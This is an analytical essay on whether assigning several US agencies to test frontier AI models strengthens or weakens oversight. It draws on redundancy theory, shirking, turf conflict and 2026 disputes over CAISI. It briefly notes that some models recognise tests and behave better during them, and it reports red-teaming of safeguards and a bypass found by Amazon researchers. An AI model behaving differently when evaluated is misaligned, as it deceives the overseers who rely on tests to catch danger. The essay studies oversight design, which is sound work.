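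In a common-mode failure, one cause disables several checkers together. Suppose each agency misses 30% of dangerous models, including 10% that every agency misses because of a shared blind spot. Each agency then independently misses about 22.2% of the other dangerous models, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222 = 0.3. Three agencies all miss 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222^3, or about 11% of dangerous models. This is about four times the 2.7% (0.3^3) they would all miss if their failures were fully independent. A fourth agency lowers the figure to about 10.2%, but adding more agencies with the same blind spot can't bring it below 10%.

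Even a small shared blind spot can matter. Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA engineering presentation, says that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures. If three agencies each had a 0.3 chance of missing a problem, this would mean a shared blind spot of 0.03, and the chance that all three missed it would be about 0.051, nearly twice what it would be if they failed independently. Jones advises that using more than two or three identical units usually adds little reliability. Agencies may differ from machines, and nobody knows the right fraction for AI testing, but there are reasons to think it is higher than a tenth.

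The agencies may use the same benchmark. If the classified test of hacking ability lacks questions about some new kind of attack, every agency that relies on it will miss the same models. The agencies may also be given the same access. If a developer gives each of them the same version of a model, with the same safeguards switched on and the same 30 days to test it, they will probably all miss any ability that takes longer to find. The framework also reportedly leaves out open models, and adding more agencies within it would not correct that.

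Few people understand both pathogens and AI models well enough to design good tests, so several agencies could end up consulting the same experts. Downer describes a three-engine airliner on which multiple engines failed because the same maintenance staff had refitted the oil lines on each engine without the necessary seals.

Some models can also recognise when they are being tested. A model that behaves better during tests could mislead every agency, and adding more tests that it can recognise would not help. Evidence from ordinary use, such as the software flaws that reach Treasury's clearinghouse, is less vulnerable to this problem.

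The agencies also have the same president. Sah (1991) argues in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* that dividing authority among more people makes a society's performance less volatile, since one bad leader does less damage. The argument applies to agencies if the quality of each agency's leader is independent of the others. Suppose each agency is equally likely to have a good director, under whom it misses 10% of dangerous models, or a poor one, under whom it misses 50%. Three agencies with independently chosen directors together miss 2.7% on average. If the directors are all good or all poor because one president chose them in the same way, the average rises to 6.3%. Shared leadership failures are a realistic worry, since the NSA lost leaders and CISA lost much of its staff under the same administration.

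Officials with the same superior may even give the same wrong answer on purpose. Landau and Chisholm recount a case from the Vietnam War, when the *New York Times* reported that Buddhists had taken over the radio station in Hue. Secretary of State Dean Rusk telephoned the American consul there, who denied it. The consul later admitted to a *Times* journalist that the report was true and said he could tell from Rusk's request what Rusk wanted to hear. A second consul might have given Rusk the same answer. The newspaper was the better check because its reporters did not work for Rusk. For the same reason, a state agency or Britain's testing institute might be a more useful additional check than another federal office.

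Engineers try to keep a system and its backup from failing for the same reason by building them differently. Downer reports that this makes systems safer than identical backups do, but less safe than full independence would. Designers with similar training tend to arrive at similar designs, and even very different designs may be based on the same assumptions about normal conditions. Using different kinds of input works better still, as when navy navigators compare a satellite position with bearings on landmarks. For AI, one agency might question the model while another studies how people use it.

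The secret drills that can check one agency could also measure how much several agencies' blind spots overlap. Suppose auditors planted a hundred dangerous models and three agencies each missed 30% of them. If the agencies' misses were independent, all three would miss about three of the same models. If 10% of the models fell in a blind spot that the agencies shared, all three would miss about eleven. But auditors can plant only dangers they have thought of. Before 1982, for example, nobody would have included volcanic ash in a drill for aviation hazards.

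### The price of another agency

Extra agencies also cost money. An engineering theorem holds that a perfectly reliable system can be built from enough unreliable components, but Sah points out that this takes infinitely many of them and therefore an infinite budget. He adds that people communicate imperfectly, so an organisation could not become perfect even if its staff cost nothing.

With a fixed budget, the government may have to choose between one good agency and several poor ones. One agency that misses 5% of dangerous models is better than three independent agencies that each miss 40%, because 6.4% of dangerous models (0.4^3) would get past all three. To match the single agency, the three could miss no more than about 37% each. If each still missed 40%, but 10% of dangerous models fell in a shared blind spot that the better agency had the money to avoid, about 13% would get past all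 three.

Whether splitting a budget among independent agencies lowers the total miss rate depends on how much each agency's miss rate falls as it spends more. If every extra million dollars removes the same proportion of an agency's remaining misses, splitting the budget makes no difference, because the proportions multiply to the same result. Splitting is better if the first few million dollars remove the largest proportion, and worse if each agency must pay for secure rooms, cleared staff and lawyers before it can test anything. Those fixed costs are probably large in classified AI testing, and CAISI's $10 million a year would not fund much testing if three offices had to share it. But closing the NSA's testing operation would not necessarily give CAISI the NSA's money.

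*Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy* (Blanken and Lepore, 2012) gives a simple test for when new money is available. If success is worth V and each unit succeeds with probability p, a second independent unit is worth adding when p(1 − p)V exceeds its cost. If p is 0.7 and catching every dangerous model would prevent $1 billion of harm a year, a second agency is worth up to $210 million a year, a third $63 million and a fourth $19 million, before counting the cost of extra false alarms. With the shared blind spot of 0.1, these figures fall to about $156 million, $35 million and $8 million. A second agency that caught everything the first one missed would be worth $300 million, so it is worth looking for an agency with different weaknesses.

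An additional agency can also create a new danger. Downer imagines an aeroplane that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane. The chance of disaster is about 2.8 per cent with two engines and about 3.9 per cent with four, because more engines can explode. Similarly, each agency that holds an unreleased model or a set of dangerous test answers is one more place from which a thief could steal them.

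### Which kind of redundancy AI testing needs

Blanken and Lepore distinguish four kinds of redundancy, according to whether the units are alike and whether the person in charge needs only the best result or can use them all. Their examples are military:

| | Only the best result is needed | All the results are useful |
|---|---|---|
| **Identical units** | True redundancy: parallel communication lines, any one of which can carry the message | Expanded capacity: the growth from 5 to 16 US armoured divisions in the Second World War |
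| **Different units** | Mission overlap: bombers, submarines and land-based missiles, any of which could have devastated the Soviet Union | Portfolio diversification: German fighter aircraft and anti-aircraft guns, both defending the same cities |

AI testing mainly needs mission overlap, in which agencies with different methods test the same models. Such agencies are less likely to all miss the same dangerous model, and one correct and convincing alarm is enough. True redundancy, in which identical teams use the same benchmark, would catch random slips, such as a technician recording the wrong score, but every team would repeat the benchmark's mistakes. Expanded capacity would help if companies produced more models than one office could test in 30 days.

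Using several independent checks matters when no single result is convincing, as with the test score and the intelligence report in the pathogen example. An official who looked only at the more alarming of the two would ignore useful evidence.

One good reason to want similar agencies is that a president who can't judge the quality of a laboratory's work can still compare it with the work of a similar laboratory. Blanken and Lepore cite the government's founding of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory as a competitor to Los Alamos. When the Navy wanted a small one-megaton warhead for its Polaris missile, Los Alamos representatives said it couldn't be done. Livermore promised to deliver it in five years, and a submarine successfully tested the missile in 1962. The comparison worked because both laboratories could attempt the same task, although they evidently disagreed about how to do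 it. Two AI testing agencies could likewise examine some of the same models for the same danger, using different experts and methods.

Agencies that test for different dangers provide no redundancy. If the NSA tests only for hacking and CAISI is the only agency testing for biological dangers, then each danger has one checker (n = 1), however many agencies are involved overall. The Energy Department's scientists could provide a second check on biological and chemical weapons, for instance by watching what a novice can do with a model's help while CAISI scores the model's answers to set questions. Trump's order on frontier models does not require the department to do this.

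## Why a second agency can weaken the first

The calculations about several checkers assumed that each agency misses the same share of dangerous models however many others are checking. Brake circuits behave like that, because adding a second circuit doesn't make the first more likely to fail. But an agency's director usually knows when another agency is testing the same model, and may decide to use scarce staff elsewhere. This is called shirking, which means that an agency does less because it expects another to do the work. Even a conscientious director with too few testers might do it.

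### Ting's model

Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, treated effort as something agencies choose. Earlier theorists had taken agencies' actions as given, which left out both competition and the temptation to rely on others. In Ting's game, a political principal, such as a president, decides how many agencies to delegate a task to. The agencies have their own policy preferences, which may be opposed to the principal's, and they choose which policy to pursue or how hard to work.

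Ting found that redundancy can help the president when the agencies don't share her aims. If she wants thorough testing and they would rather see new models in use quickly, a single agency may do very little testing. Redundancy helps less if even one agency has preferences fairly close to hers. Several agencies may then achieve less than one would alone because they face a collective action problem, in which all of them benefit from the work and each would prefer that another did it. An agency that worries about pathogens as much as the president does would probably test thoroughly if it were the only one, but when other agencies share the job, it can hope that they will do it.

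A president who has filled the agencies with people who share her concerns has less to gain from duplication than one who inherited unsympathetic agencies.

Redundancy may also be unnecessary if the president can end an agency's jurisdiction, presumably because the threat of losing the task is enough to make the agency work. President Trump has this power over much of AI oversight because he assigned the tasks himself. But the threat works only if he can tell when an agency is neglecting its task, which is hard when the dangers are rare. For catastrophic risks, the threat therefore looks like a weak substitute for redundancy.

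### A game with two agencies

A much simpler game than Ting's illustrates how a second agency can leave a government worse off. Agencies A and B can each test the same dangerous model. Testing costs an agency c and finds the danger with probability p, independently of the other agency's result. If either agency finds the danger, both gain V, since both escape the blame for a disaster. Assume that pV is greater than c, so an agency on its own would always test, and would miss the danger with probability 1 − p.

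Now suppose A thinks that B will test with probability q. B will then find the danger with probability pq. A's test matters only if A finds the danger and B doesn't, which happens with probability p(1 − pq). Testing is therefore worth it to A if p(1 − pq)V is greater than c.

If A were sure that B would test, A's gain from testing would be p(1 − p)V. If A were sure that B wouldn't, it would be pV. When c lies between these two amounts, each agency wants to test only if the other one doesn't. If neither knows who will look, the symmetric equilibrium is a mixed one, in which each agency tests with a probability that leaves the other indifferent:

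p(1 − pq)V = c, so 1 − pq = c/pV.

Each agency fails to find the danger with probability 1 − pq, either because it didn't test or because its test missed. Both fail with probability (c/pV)².

| | p = 0.6, V = 10, c = 3 | p = 0.9, V = 10, c = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one agency alone misses | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Chance that two agencies both miss, if neither knows who will look | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Chance that two agencies both miss, if both always test | 0.16 | 0.01 |
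| Chance that a given agency tests in the mixed equilibrium | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| Chance that nobody tests in the mixed equilibrium | 0.03 | 0.40 |

When the test costs 3, adding a second agency helps, though less than it would if both always tested. When the test costs 6, adding a second agency more than quadruples the chance of missing the danger, and about 40 per cent of the time neither agency tests. A very good test makes it more tempting to leave testing to the other agency, because if B has probably found the danger, A has little left to find.

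A third agency makes things worse in both cases. With n agencies, the same reasoning gives a total miss probability of (c/pV)^(n/(n − 1)), which rises as n grows. When the test costs 3, three agencies miss 35 per cent of the time and five miss 42 per cent of the time, slightly more often than one agency alone.

The president can remove this loss by telling A to test and telling B that A is doing it. A will then test, because pV exceeds c, and the chance of a miss in the expensive case falls from 0.44 back to 0.10. But when the test costs only 3, giving the job to A alone would raise the chance of a miss from 0.25 to 0.40. The president would do better to order both agencies to test, which would lower it to 0.16. She would also have to check that they obeyed, because once one agency tests, a test by the other costs it 3 and gains it only 2.4.

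She could change the rewards instead. If an agency gained V only when its own tests found the danger, testing would be worth pV to it whatever the other agency did, and both would test.

Real agencies can ask each other who is testing what. The game describes them best when secrecy or unclear orders prevent that, and Trump's executive order does not specify who runs the reviews.

Agencies can also test half-heartedly, which isn't an option in the game. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng 2005) models a team in which each member chooses how often to miss errors. Missing fewer errors takes more effort, and every member receives the same punishment if an error gets past the whole team. Cheng proves that each member misses errors more often as the team grows. Whether the team as a whole also misses more depends on how quickly the required effort rises as a member misses fewer errors.

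Adding agencies does not change the overall miss rate if each extra unit of effort removes the same proportion of an agency's remaining misses. This is also the borderline for splitting a fixed budget. If one agency alone would miss 10 per cent of dangerous models, two would each relax until they missed about 32 per cent, and three until they missed about 46 per cent. Together they would still miss 10 per cent, and the three agencies would do only as much testing as one. Adding agencies lowers the overall miss rate if the first units of effort remove the largest proportion of misses, and raises it if the proportion grows with effort.

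Sharing results can add to the temptation to leave the work to another agency. Gailmard's *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* models several legislative overseers who can each audit the same agency at a cost, and who all learn something from any one audit. For some audit costs, they audit less than would serve their joint interests. AI agencies may face a similar trade-off. Sharing test results helps officials combine separate signals, but it also gives each agency a reason to wait for another's results. A president who orders agencies to share results should probably first decide what each agency will collect.

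### Sagan's three ways for redundancy to backfire

After the September 11 attacks, the United States rushed more guards to its nuclear facilities, and experts urged Congress to add still more. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that extra guards could increase the risks they were meant to reduce. He gave three reasons, which he called common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

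An extra component can cause a common-mode failure, which Sagan calls a common-mode error. For example, an added aeroplane engine may explode and destroy the others. In a passage that Farnam Street quotes, Sagan assumes that 40 per cent of engine failures do this. He says Boeing used this kind of analysis when it decided to put two engines on the 777 instead of three or more. A guard at a nuclear plant who works for the terrorists poses the same kind of risk as the exploding engine.

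Arms Control Wonk's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009) retells an earlier case from Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety*. During the Cold War, the US Strategic Air Command kept a B-52 bomber circling over the early-warning radar at Thule. If headquarters lost contact with the radar, it could ask the crew whether an attack had destroyed the radar or its communications had failed. One of these bombers crashed about seven miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, the crash would have destroyed both the radar and its backup, and headquarters might have concluded that a nuclear attack had begun.

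The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded facilities outside the nuclear industry. This shows that the danger from disloyal guards is real, but not that hiring more guards leads to more thefts.

In the two-agency game, a second agency can weaken the first through social shirking. Sagan says that people or groups become less reliable "in the belief that others will take up the slack", and that engineers rarely study this because their backup units are usually objects, which are unaware of each other. Psychologists have documented something similar in the bystander effect, where a witness to an emergency is less likely to act when there are other witnesses.

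Bystanders may also take each other's calm as evidence that nothing is wrong. Agencies could do the same even if they have all done their tests. If CAISI's staff see an odd biology score and hear no concern from the NSA, they may decide that the score means nothing, while the NSA's staff conclude the same from CAISI's silence.

The designer Don Norman gives an example in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, even though more than 100 people had helped review it. Norman suspects they missed the problem partly because there were so many of them. He may be right, but the crash alone doesn't establish this, since the reviewers could also have shared a blind spot, for instance by all relying on the same drawings.

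Overcompensation means taking more risks because a system seems safer. Sagan cites research finding that child poisonings increased after laws required childproof caps on aspirin bottles, because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet.

Farnam Street also reprints an account that explains the Challenger launch this way. Four senior managers at Morton Thiokol first supported a delay because of the cold, but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second O-ring. Other scholars have blamed pressure to launch, or a culture that had come to accept known risks, and the managers' reversal doesn't rule out either explanation.

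An AI company might likewise release a model that it would otherwise have held back, because several agencies have looked at it. Such overcompensation would increase the number of dangerous models the agencies have to catch, without making them any worse at catching them. If a second agency cut the share of dangerous models that get through from 30 to 9 per cent, the number of dangerous models would have to more than triple before the public was worse off.

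### How strong are these effects?

Sagan showed that these things can happen, but not how much they matter. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards can't be treated as independent machine parts, and added reasons why hiring more of them might lower their quality. Managers in a hurry may impose overtime, skimp on background checks and training, or hold down pay. Interviews with guards suggested that all of this had happened at some American nuclear plants after 2001. A rush to staff several AI testing offices could lower standards in a similar way.

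But Bunn also saw ways that adding guards can improve security. Some guards said they would probably run if terrorists attacked, because they would be hopelessly outgunned. With enough colleagues, they might stay and fight. A larger force can also require two people to be present for every critical task, and one traitor is a serious problem among five defenders but probably not among twenty. Similarly, an AI agency may be more willing to object to a powerful company's release if it expects another agency to back it up.

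Bunn's main complaint was that nobody knew how strong any of these effects were. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a single guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is completely ineffective. Bunn thought it more plausible that each new guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by some fraction, such as 0.85 or 0.95. The table shows the force's chance of success under each assumption, if one effective guard is enough.

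| Guards | Each new guard subtracts 15 points | Each new guard multiplies by 0.85 | Each new guard multiplies by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The assumptions give very different results for six guards but similar results for two. Even with Sagan's numbers, adding a second guard helps. This is somewhat reassuring for AI testing, where the realistic choice is between one, two or three agencies for each danger.

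A second agency can still do harm, as the expensive case in the two-agency game shows, but only if the agencies' effort falls a long way. If one agency alone finds 70 per cent of dangerous models, adding a second whose misses are independent of the first's makes detection worse only if each agency's own rate drops below about 45 per cent.

Bunn also objected to measuring effectiveness without specifying the threat. A force that can reliably beat three attackers may be useless against ten, so extra guards who add little against a small attack may be essential against a large one. Similarly, a second AI office that adds little when models are easy to test may be needed once they become harder to test.

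Other critics doubted that the number of guards was the right thing to study. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, replied that redundancy has little relevance to nuclear security, partly because one guard can't necessarily do the whole force's job. Westrum (2004), in *Increasing the number of guards at nuclear power plants*, thought that a plant's culture mattered more, and that adding guards to a plant with a poor culture would improve very little. John Carroll argued that the most important effect of redundancy is that it makes people feel safe. According to the summary of his reply in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008), real safety requires attention both to how people design a system and to how they operate it. Having three agencies to test AI could similarly reassure a president, even if each agency was waiting for the others to act.

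### What the simulation supported

Ghaffarzadegan built a computer model of a security force to examine Sagan's three mechanisms. In a conference version of the paper, the model starts with eight guards at sites that need ten. Managers notice the shortfall after a delay and keep hiring until they think security is adequate or the money runs out. When none of Sagan's mechanisms are included, hiring solves the problem.

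Security rose at first as the managers hired more guards, then fell because of common-mode error. The managers could supervise only a limited number of guards, so as the force grew, a larger share of recruits turned out to be infiltrators. The managers responded by hiring still more people, which reduced security further.

With social shirking alone, security still reached the target, but the sites needed many more guards than they otherwise would have. When common-mode error was also present, shirking made security worse because the extra hiring let in more infiltrators.

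This result depends on what Ghaffarzadegan assumed about shirking. A guard's effectiveness falls from 1 at the normal force size to 0.7 at 1.2 times that size, 0.6 at 1.5 times and 0.55 at twice, and then stops falling. If the normal force is ten guards, twelve do the work of 8.4, fifteen the work of 9 and twenty the work of 11, so doubling the force adds only 10 per cent to its power. The managers succeed because they keep hiring until they get past the dip. A government that stopped at twelve would have paid for two more guards and got less security than it had with ten.

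Overcompensation didn't backfire on its own either. As security improved, the managers opened more risky facilities, until the force was only just adequate again. Infiltration could then bring the system down over a longer period, however weak the terrorists were at the start. When Ghaffarzadegan had the managers improve their supervision as they enlarged the force, security reached the target and stayed close to it.

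The simulation helps show which combinations of Sagan's mechanisms are dangerous, but it can't show whether real guards shirk, because Ghaffarzadegan built shirking into the model. In a discussion published by CISAC (2017), a security research centre at Stanford, Sagan recalled that his exchange with Bunn had made both of them realise how little good empirical work there was on disloyal insiders.

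### What would show shirking among AI evaluators

Sagan, Ting and their critics didn't study AI testing, so evidence that AI evaluators shirk would have to come from the evaluators' own records or from experiments on them. The public record of the American reviews can't settle the question because it has too little detail for outsiders to compare how long each office spent on a model or which tests it skipped.

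An auditor with access to those records could check whether CAISI's work on hacking fell relative to its work on biology after the NSA joined the hacking tests. A relative decline would be consistent with shirking, but also with a sensible division of labour in which the NSA took over the tests that CAISI dropped. The auditor would need to check whether the NSA had picked up every dropped test, and whether budget cuts could explain the decline.

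An experiment would be more convincing. Bunn suggested measuring how guards perform in forces of different sizes during the mock attacks that nuclear plants already conduct, in which both sides carry something like laser-tag weapons. He wanted people independent of the guard force to design the exercises, since guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they shirk. He also recognised that guards who know they are being tested will probably shirk less than usual.

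Auditors could do the same with planted dangerous models. They would tell the testers, at random, either that nobody else was examining a model or that another agency was examining it too. If testers found 70 per cent of the dangers when they thought they were alone and 60 per cent when they thought another agency was also looking, they would be shirking somewhat, but two agencies would still find 84 per cent between them. If the rate fell to 40 per cent, two agencies would find only 64 per cent, and the government would be better off with one. Auditors would need roughly 60 planted models in each condition to tell whether a fall from 70 to 45 per cent was due to chance.

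The government and the companies could also shirk by relying on each other, since companies test their own models and may hire outside evaluators. A company might shorten its biology tests once it knows that CAISI will run some, and CAISI might skip a test because the company has reported a clean result. The clearest sign would be a company safety report that relies on a government review that was itself based on the company's data. Auditors could look for this by tracing each safety claim back to whoever ran the test.

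A company also loses money if a test delays its product, so its aims may differ from the government's more than another agency's would. Ting's model is about government agencies, but if it also applies to companies, a government check on a company is more useful than a second government check on an agency that already wants to find the danger. The government would lose much of that benefit if its testers did less whenever a company said it had already looked for the danger.

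## Turf conflict and withheld information

Agencies sometimes leave work to each other, but they can also fight over it. In a turf conflict, they compete to control a task, the information that comes with it, or the standing it brings. An agency may try to win by withholding findings from a rival or excluding it from meetings. These tactics can weaken oversight even though an agency that wants to test frontier models, unlike one that shirks, will presumably test them.

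### What agencies fight over

Money is an obvious motive for turf conflict. In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), the economist William Niskanen assumed that the head of an agency wants the largest possible budget, because pay, staff and reputation tend to grow with it. The agency knows what its work costs and the legislature doesn't, so the agency can offer one large programme that the legislature must accept or reject as a whole.

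Suppose an office's first model test each year is worth $10 million to the public, each further test is worth $100,000 less than the one before, and every test costs $6 million. The government should stop at about 40 tests, because the next one would be worth less than it costs. But 80 tests would cost $480 million and be worth about the same, so a legislature that had to choose between 80 tests and none would just about accept them. An agency that wanted the biggest budget would ask for 80. If Niskanen is right, a government with several AI offices may waste money, but at least one office will volunteer for any task that comes with funding.

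The political scientist James Q. Wilson disagreed in *Bureaucracy* (1989). He accepted that agency heads like money, but argued that they will often give it up for autonomy. An autonomous agency has few rivals for its task and few superiors telling it how to work, and its staff agree about what their job is. A new task can bring money but threaten that autonomy. J. Edgar Hoover, for instance, kept the FBI out of drug investigations for decades, partly because he feared they would corrupt his agents.

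Wilson advised agency heads who want to keep their autonomy to look for tasks that nobody else performs and to fight any agency that tries to take those tasks over. He also advised them to be wary of joint ventures and to avoid tasks that are far from the agency's main mission or that will divide its supporters. An AI office that followed this advice would fiercely defend its hacking tests, and might turn down even a well-funded joint biology project with another department.

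The events of 2026 fit Wilson's account somewhat better than Niskanen's. Trump's June order on frontier models came with no new money, yet officials fought over the testing role before and after he signed it. But they may have expected money to follow. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that a draft House bill would authorise $100 million for CAISI, so whoever held the testing role could hope for a much larger budget.

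### Why an agency might keep a finding to itself

Suppose agencies A and B regularly find evidence that means little until someone combines it with the other agency's, like the test score and the intelligence report in the pathogen example. They catch 20 per cent of the dangers if neither shares its evidence, 50 per cent if one does, and 80 per cent if both do. Catching every danger would be worth 10 to each agency.

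Sharing lowers an agency's payoff by 4 because the rival agency may take the credit, or use the finding to argue that it should have the task. The finding may also leak and anger the company that provided the model, or expose a mistake in the agency's own work. The table gives A's payoff and then B's.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **A withholds** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

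Each agency is better off by 1 if it withholds information, whatever the other does. So both withhold and get 2, although each would have got 4 if both had shared. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the public loses far more than the agencies do, because they catch 20 per cent of dangers instead of 80.

Agencies that deal with each other repeatedly can escape the dilemma. Suppose each shares until it notices the other withholding, then never shares again. Let p be the chance that the relationship lasts another round. If B always notices, sharing throughout is worth 4/(1 − p) to A, while withholding is worth 5 now and 2 in each later round, or 5 + 2p/(1 − p) in total. Sharing is at least as good if p is 1/3 or more.

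But it's hard to notice when someone withholds information. If B notices A withholding only with probability d each time, the relationship's chance of surviving each round, p, must be at least 1/(1 + 2d). When B notices a quarter of the time, p must be at least two-thirds. Directors who leave after a few months make p small, and secrecy makes d small. A president who can't change either could still reduce what agencies give up by sharing, such as by giving them credit for leads they pass on. In this example, once an agency gives up less than 3 by sharing, it is better off sharing whatever the other agency does.

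Agencies sometimes withhold information for reasons other than protecting their turf. Some findings would reveal an intelligence source or help an attacker. The White House order makes the government's access to unreleased models subject to confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure requirements. Officials can also use such reasons as an excuse, and outsiders will rarely be able to tell whether they are sincere.

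### How rivalry can bring facts to light

Rivals also have reasons to reveal information. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), studied a decision-maker who depends on people with a stake in the decision. These people can hide facts but can't fake them. If their interests are sufficiently opposed, at least one of them will want to reveal any important fact that another wants to hide. The decision-maker can then do well without much expertise.

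President Franklin Roosevelt is the usual example from government. He gave his subordinates overlapping assignments and let them quarrel, which brought him facts and choices that might not have reached him through a clear chain of command.

In the pathogen example, an office that wants stricter controls would show the president the alarming biology score. An office that wants a quick release would show him that the company's safeguards block most of the dangerous answers. He needs both facts, but the rivalry provides them only if both offices have access to the model and he is willing to hear from both. It also fails when both offices want to hide the same thing, such as a danger they both missed.

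Rivalry between agencies has informed the public about American AI policy. Much of what outsiders know about the government's reviews comes from officials who described the contest to reporters, often anonymously. Some presumably talked because they were losing. Their accounts are partial and sometimes contradict each other, so they are better evidence that there was a contest than of what happened in it.

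### The contest over AI testing in 2026

In April, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, but he was out after four days. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The Pentagon had recently labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives Commerce's milder account, that the department picked someone else, Chris Fall, while Burns was still going through the hiring process. Neither account describes another agency trying to take CAISI's work, so a turf conflict was apparently not the reason CAISI lost a respected technical leader.

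The question of who should test AI models came up within days. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director held two meetings with industry in late April and was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models that federal, state and local governments use.

On 5 May, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Miami Herald noted that, according to the announcement, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations. A few days later the announcement disappeared from the website. The Next Web reported that CAISI's staff removed it on instructions that gave no reason. Gold reported in *‘It feels like early COVID’* (CNN, August) that the White House had asked for the deletion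 because the announcement would conflict with an executive order that Trump planned to sign.

The agreements evidently survived, since Commerce later used its review process for Google's models. But for several weeks, officials in other departments could not have learned from CAISI's website that the centre had access to models from three more companies.

By then, according to The Next Web, people involved were calling the dispute a "knife fight". The National Cyber Director's office had proposed a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence. Supporters thought intelligence agencies should examine any model as good at hacking as Mythos before its release. Commerce officials objected that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily and that other countries would see American safety tests as a weapon. A third group, of pro-industry aides, wanted as little regulation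 as possible.

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony, saying he worried that it could weaken America's lead in AI. He reportedly did so after David Sacks, his former AI czar, raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The Next Web reported that the draft would have given CAISI a formal mandate, but Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) calls it nearly identical to the order that Trump signed on 2 June, which made Commerce a consultant to the three agencies in charge of testing for hacking. If the White House deleted the May announcement because it conflicted with the planned order, Lennett's description seems more likely, since an order that gave CAISI a formal mandate to test models would hardly have conflicted with news that it was testing them.

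A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes the Journal's report, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The Journal's sources saw the order as a win for him and for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Some officials complained that the order assigned work CAISI was already doing to a new group.

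The two winners then fell out. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported on 18 June that Cairncross thought Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had been too slow. A White House spokeswoman said the two men were working closely together.

It was still unclear whether the NSA or Commerce would do the testing. Gold found that some officials wanted to route it through the NSA, which already worked with CAISI. Others said that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's rules for sensitive information would complicate matters. Meanwhile, CAISI had been told to step back, stop communicating with the public, and not meet with other agencies. The ban can't have been total the whole time, because Axios reported that Fall was holding technical meetings in Washington in mid-June. He resigned in July after about three months in the job.

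Members of both parties objected. In June, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser asking them to let the NSA and CAISI work together and to let CAISI publish where possible. In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked Commerce to justify the leadership changes, the deleted announcement and the publication halt.

The halt was shorter and narrower than many reports suggest. The publications page of NIST, the centre's parent body, shows that the centre released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) on 17 July, less than six weeks after the Journal's story. The assessment found that the Chinese model's safeguards allowed help with hacking and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did. A joint assessment with Britain's AI Security Institute of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, followed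 six days later. In November ABC News still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. By December the centre had also published on a third Chinese model and issued guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing.

However, the page lists no new report devoted to an American model. Khanna also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results on whether Chinese models repeat government propaganda, although Trump had requested that research in his own AI plan. So the government allowed some publications again, but readers still could not see how CAISI judged the world's most capable models, which were American.

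October reports that Commerce was running the reviews suggest that it had regained at least part of the task. According to a November report, the White House had asked CAISI's staff to answer informally to one of its own offices. Wilson's concept of autonomy includes freedom from political superiors as well as from rivals, so CAISI could have strengthened its position relative to the NSA and still become less autonomous.

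### The June export controls on Anthropic's models

The last of the four steps of detection is getting a finding to someone who can act on it. In June 2026, a warning about an AI model reached such a person within about a day, but it didn't come from any of the offices that test models.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive use. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the company, the US government, Britain's institute and several private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks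 a wide range of dangerous abilities. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around one of Fable's safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble in which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the finding to Bessent. Treasury does not oversee model testing, but Axios' sources said the private sector trusted Bessent. On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

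#### The government's reasons and the company's objection

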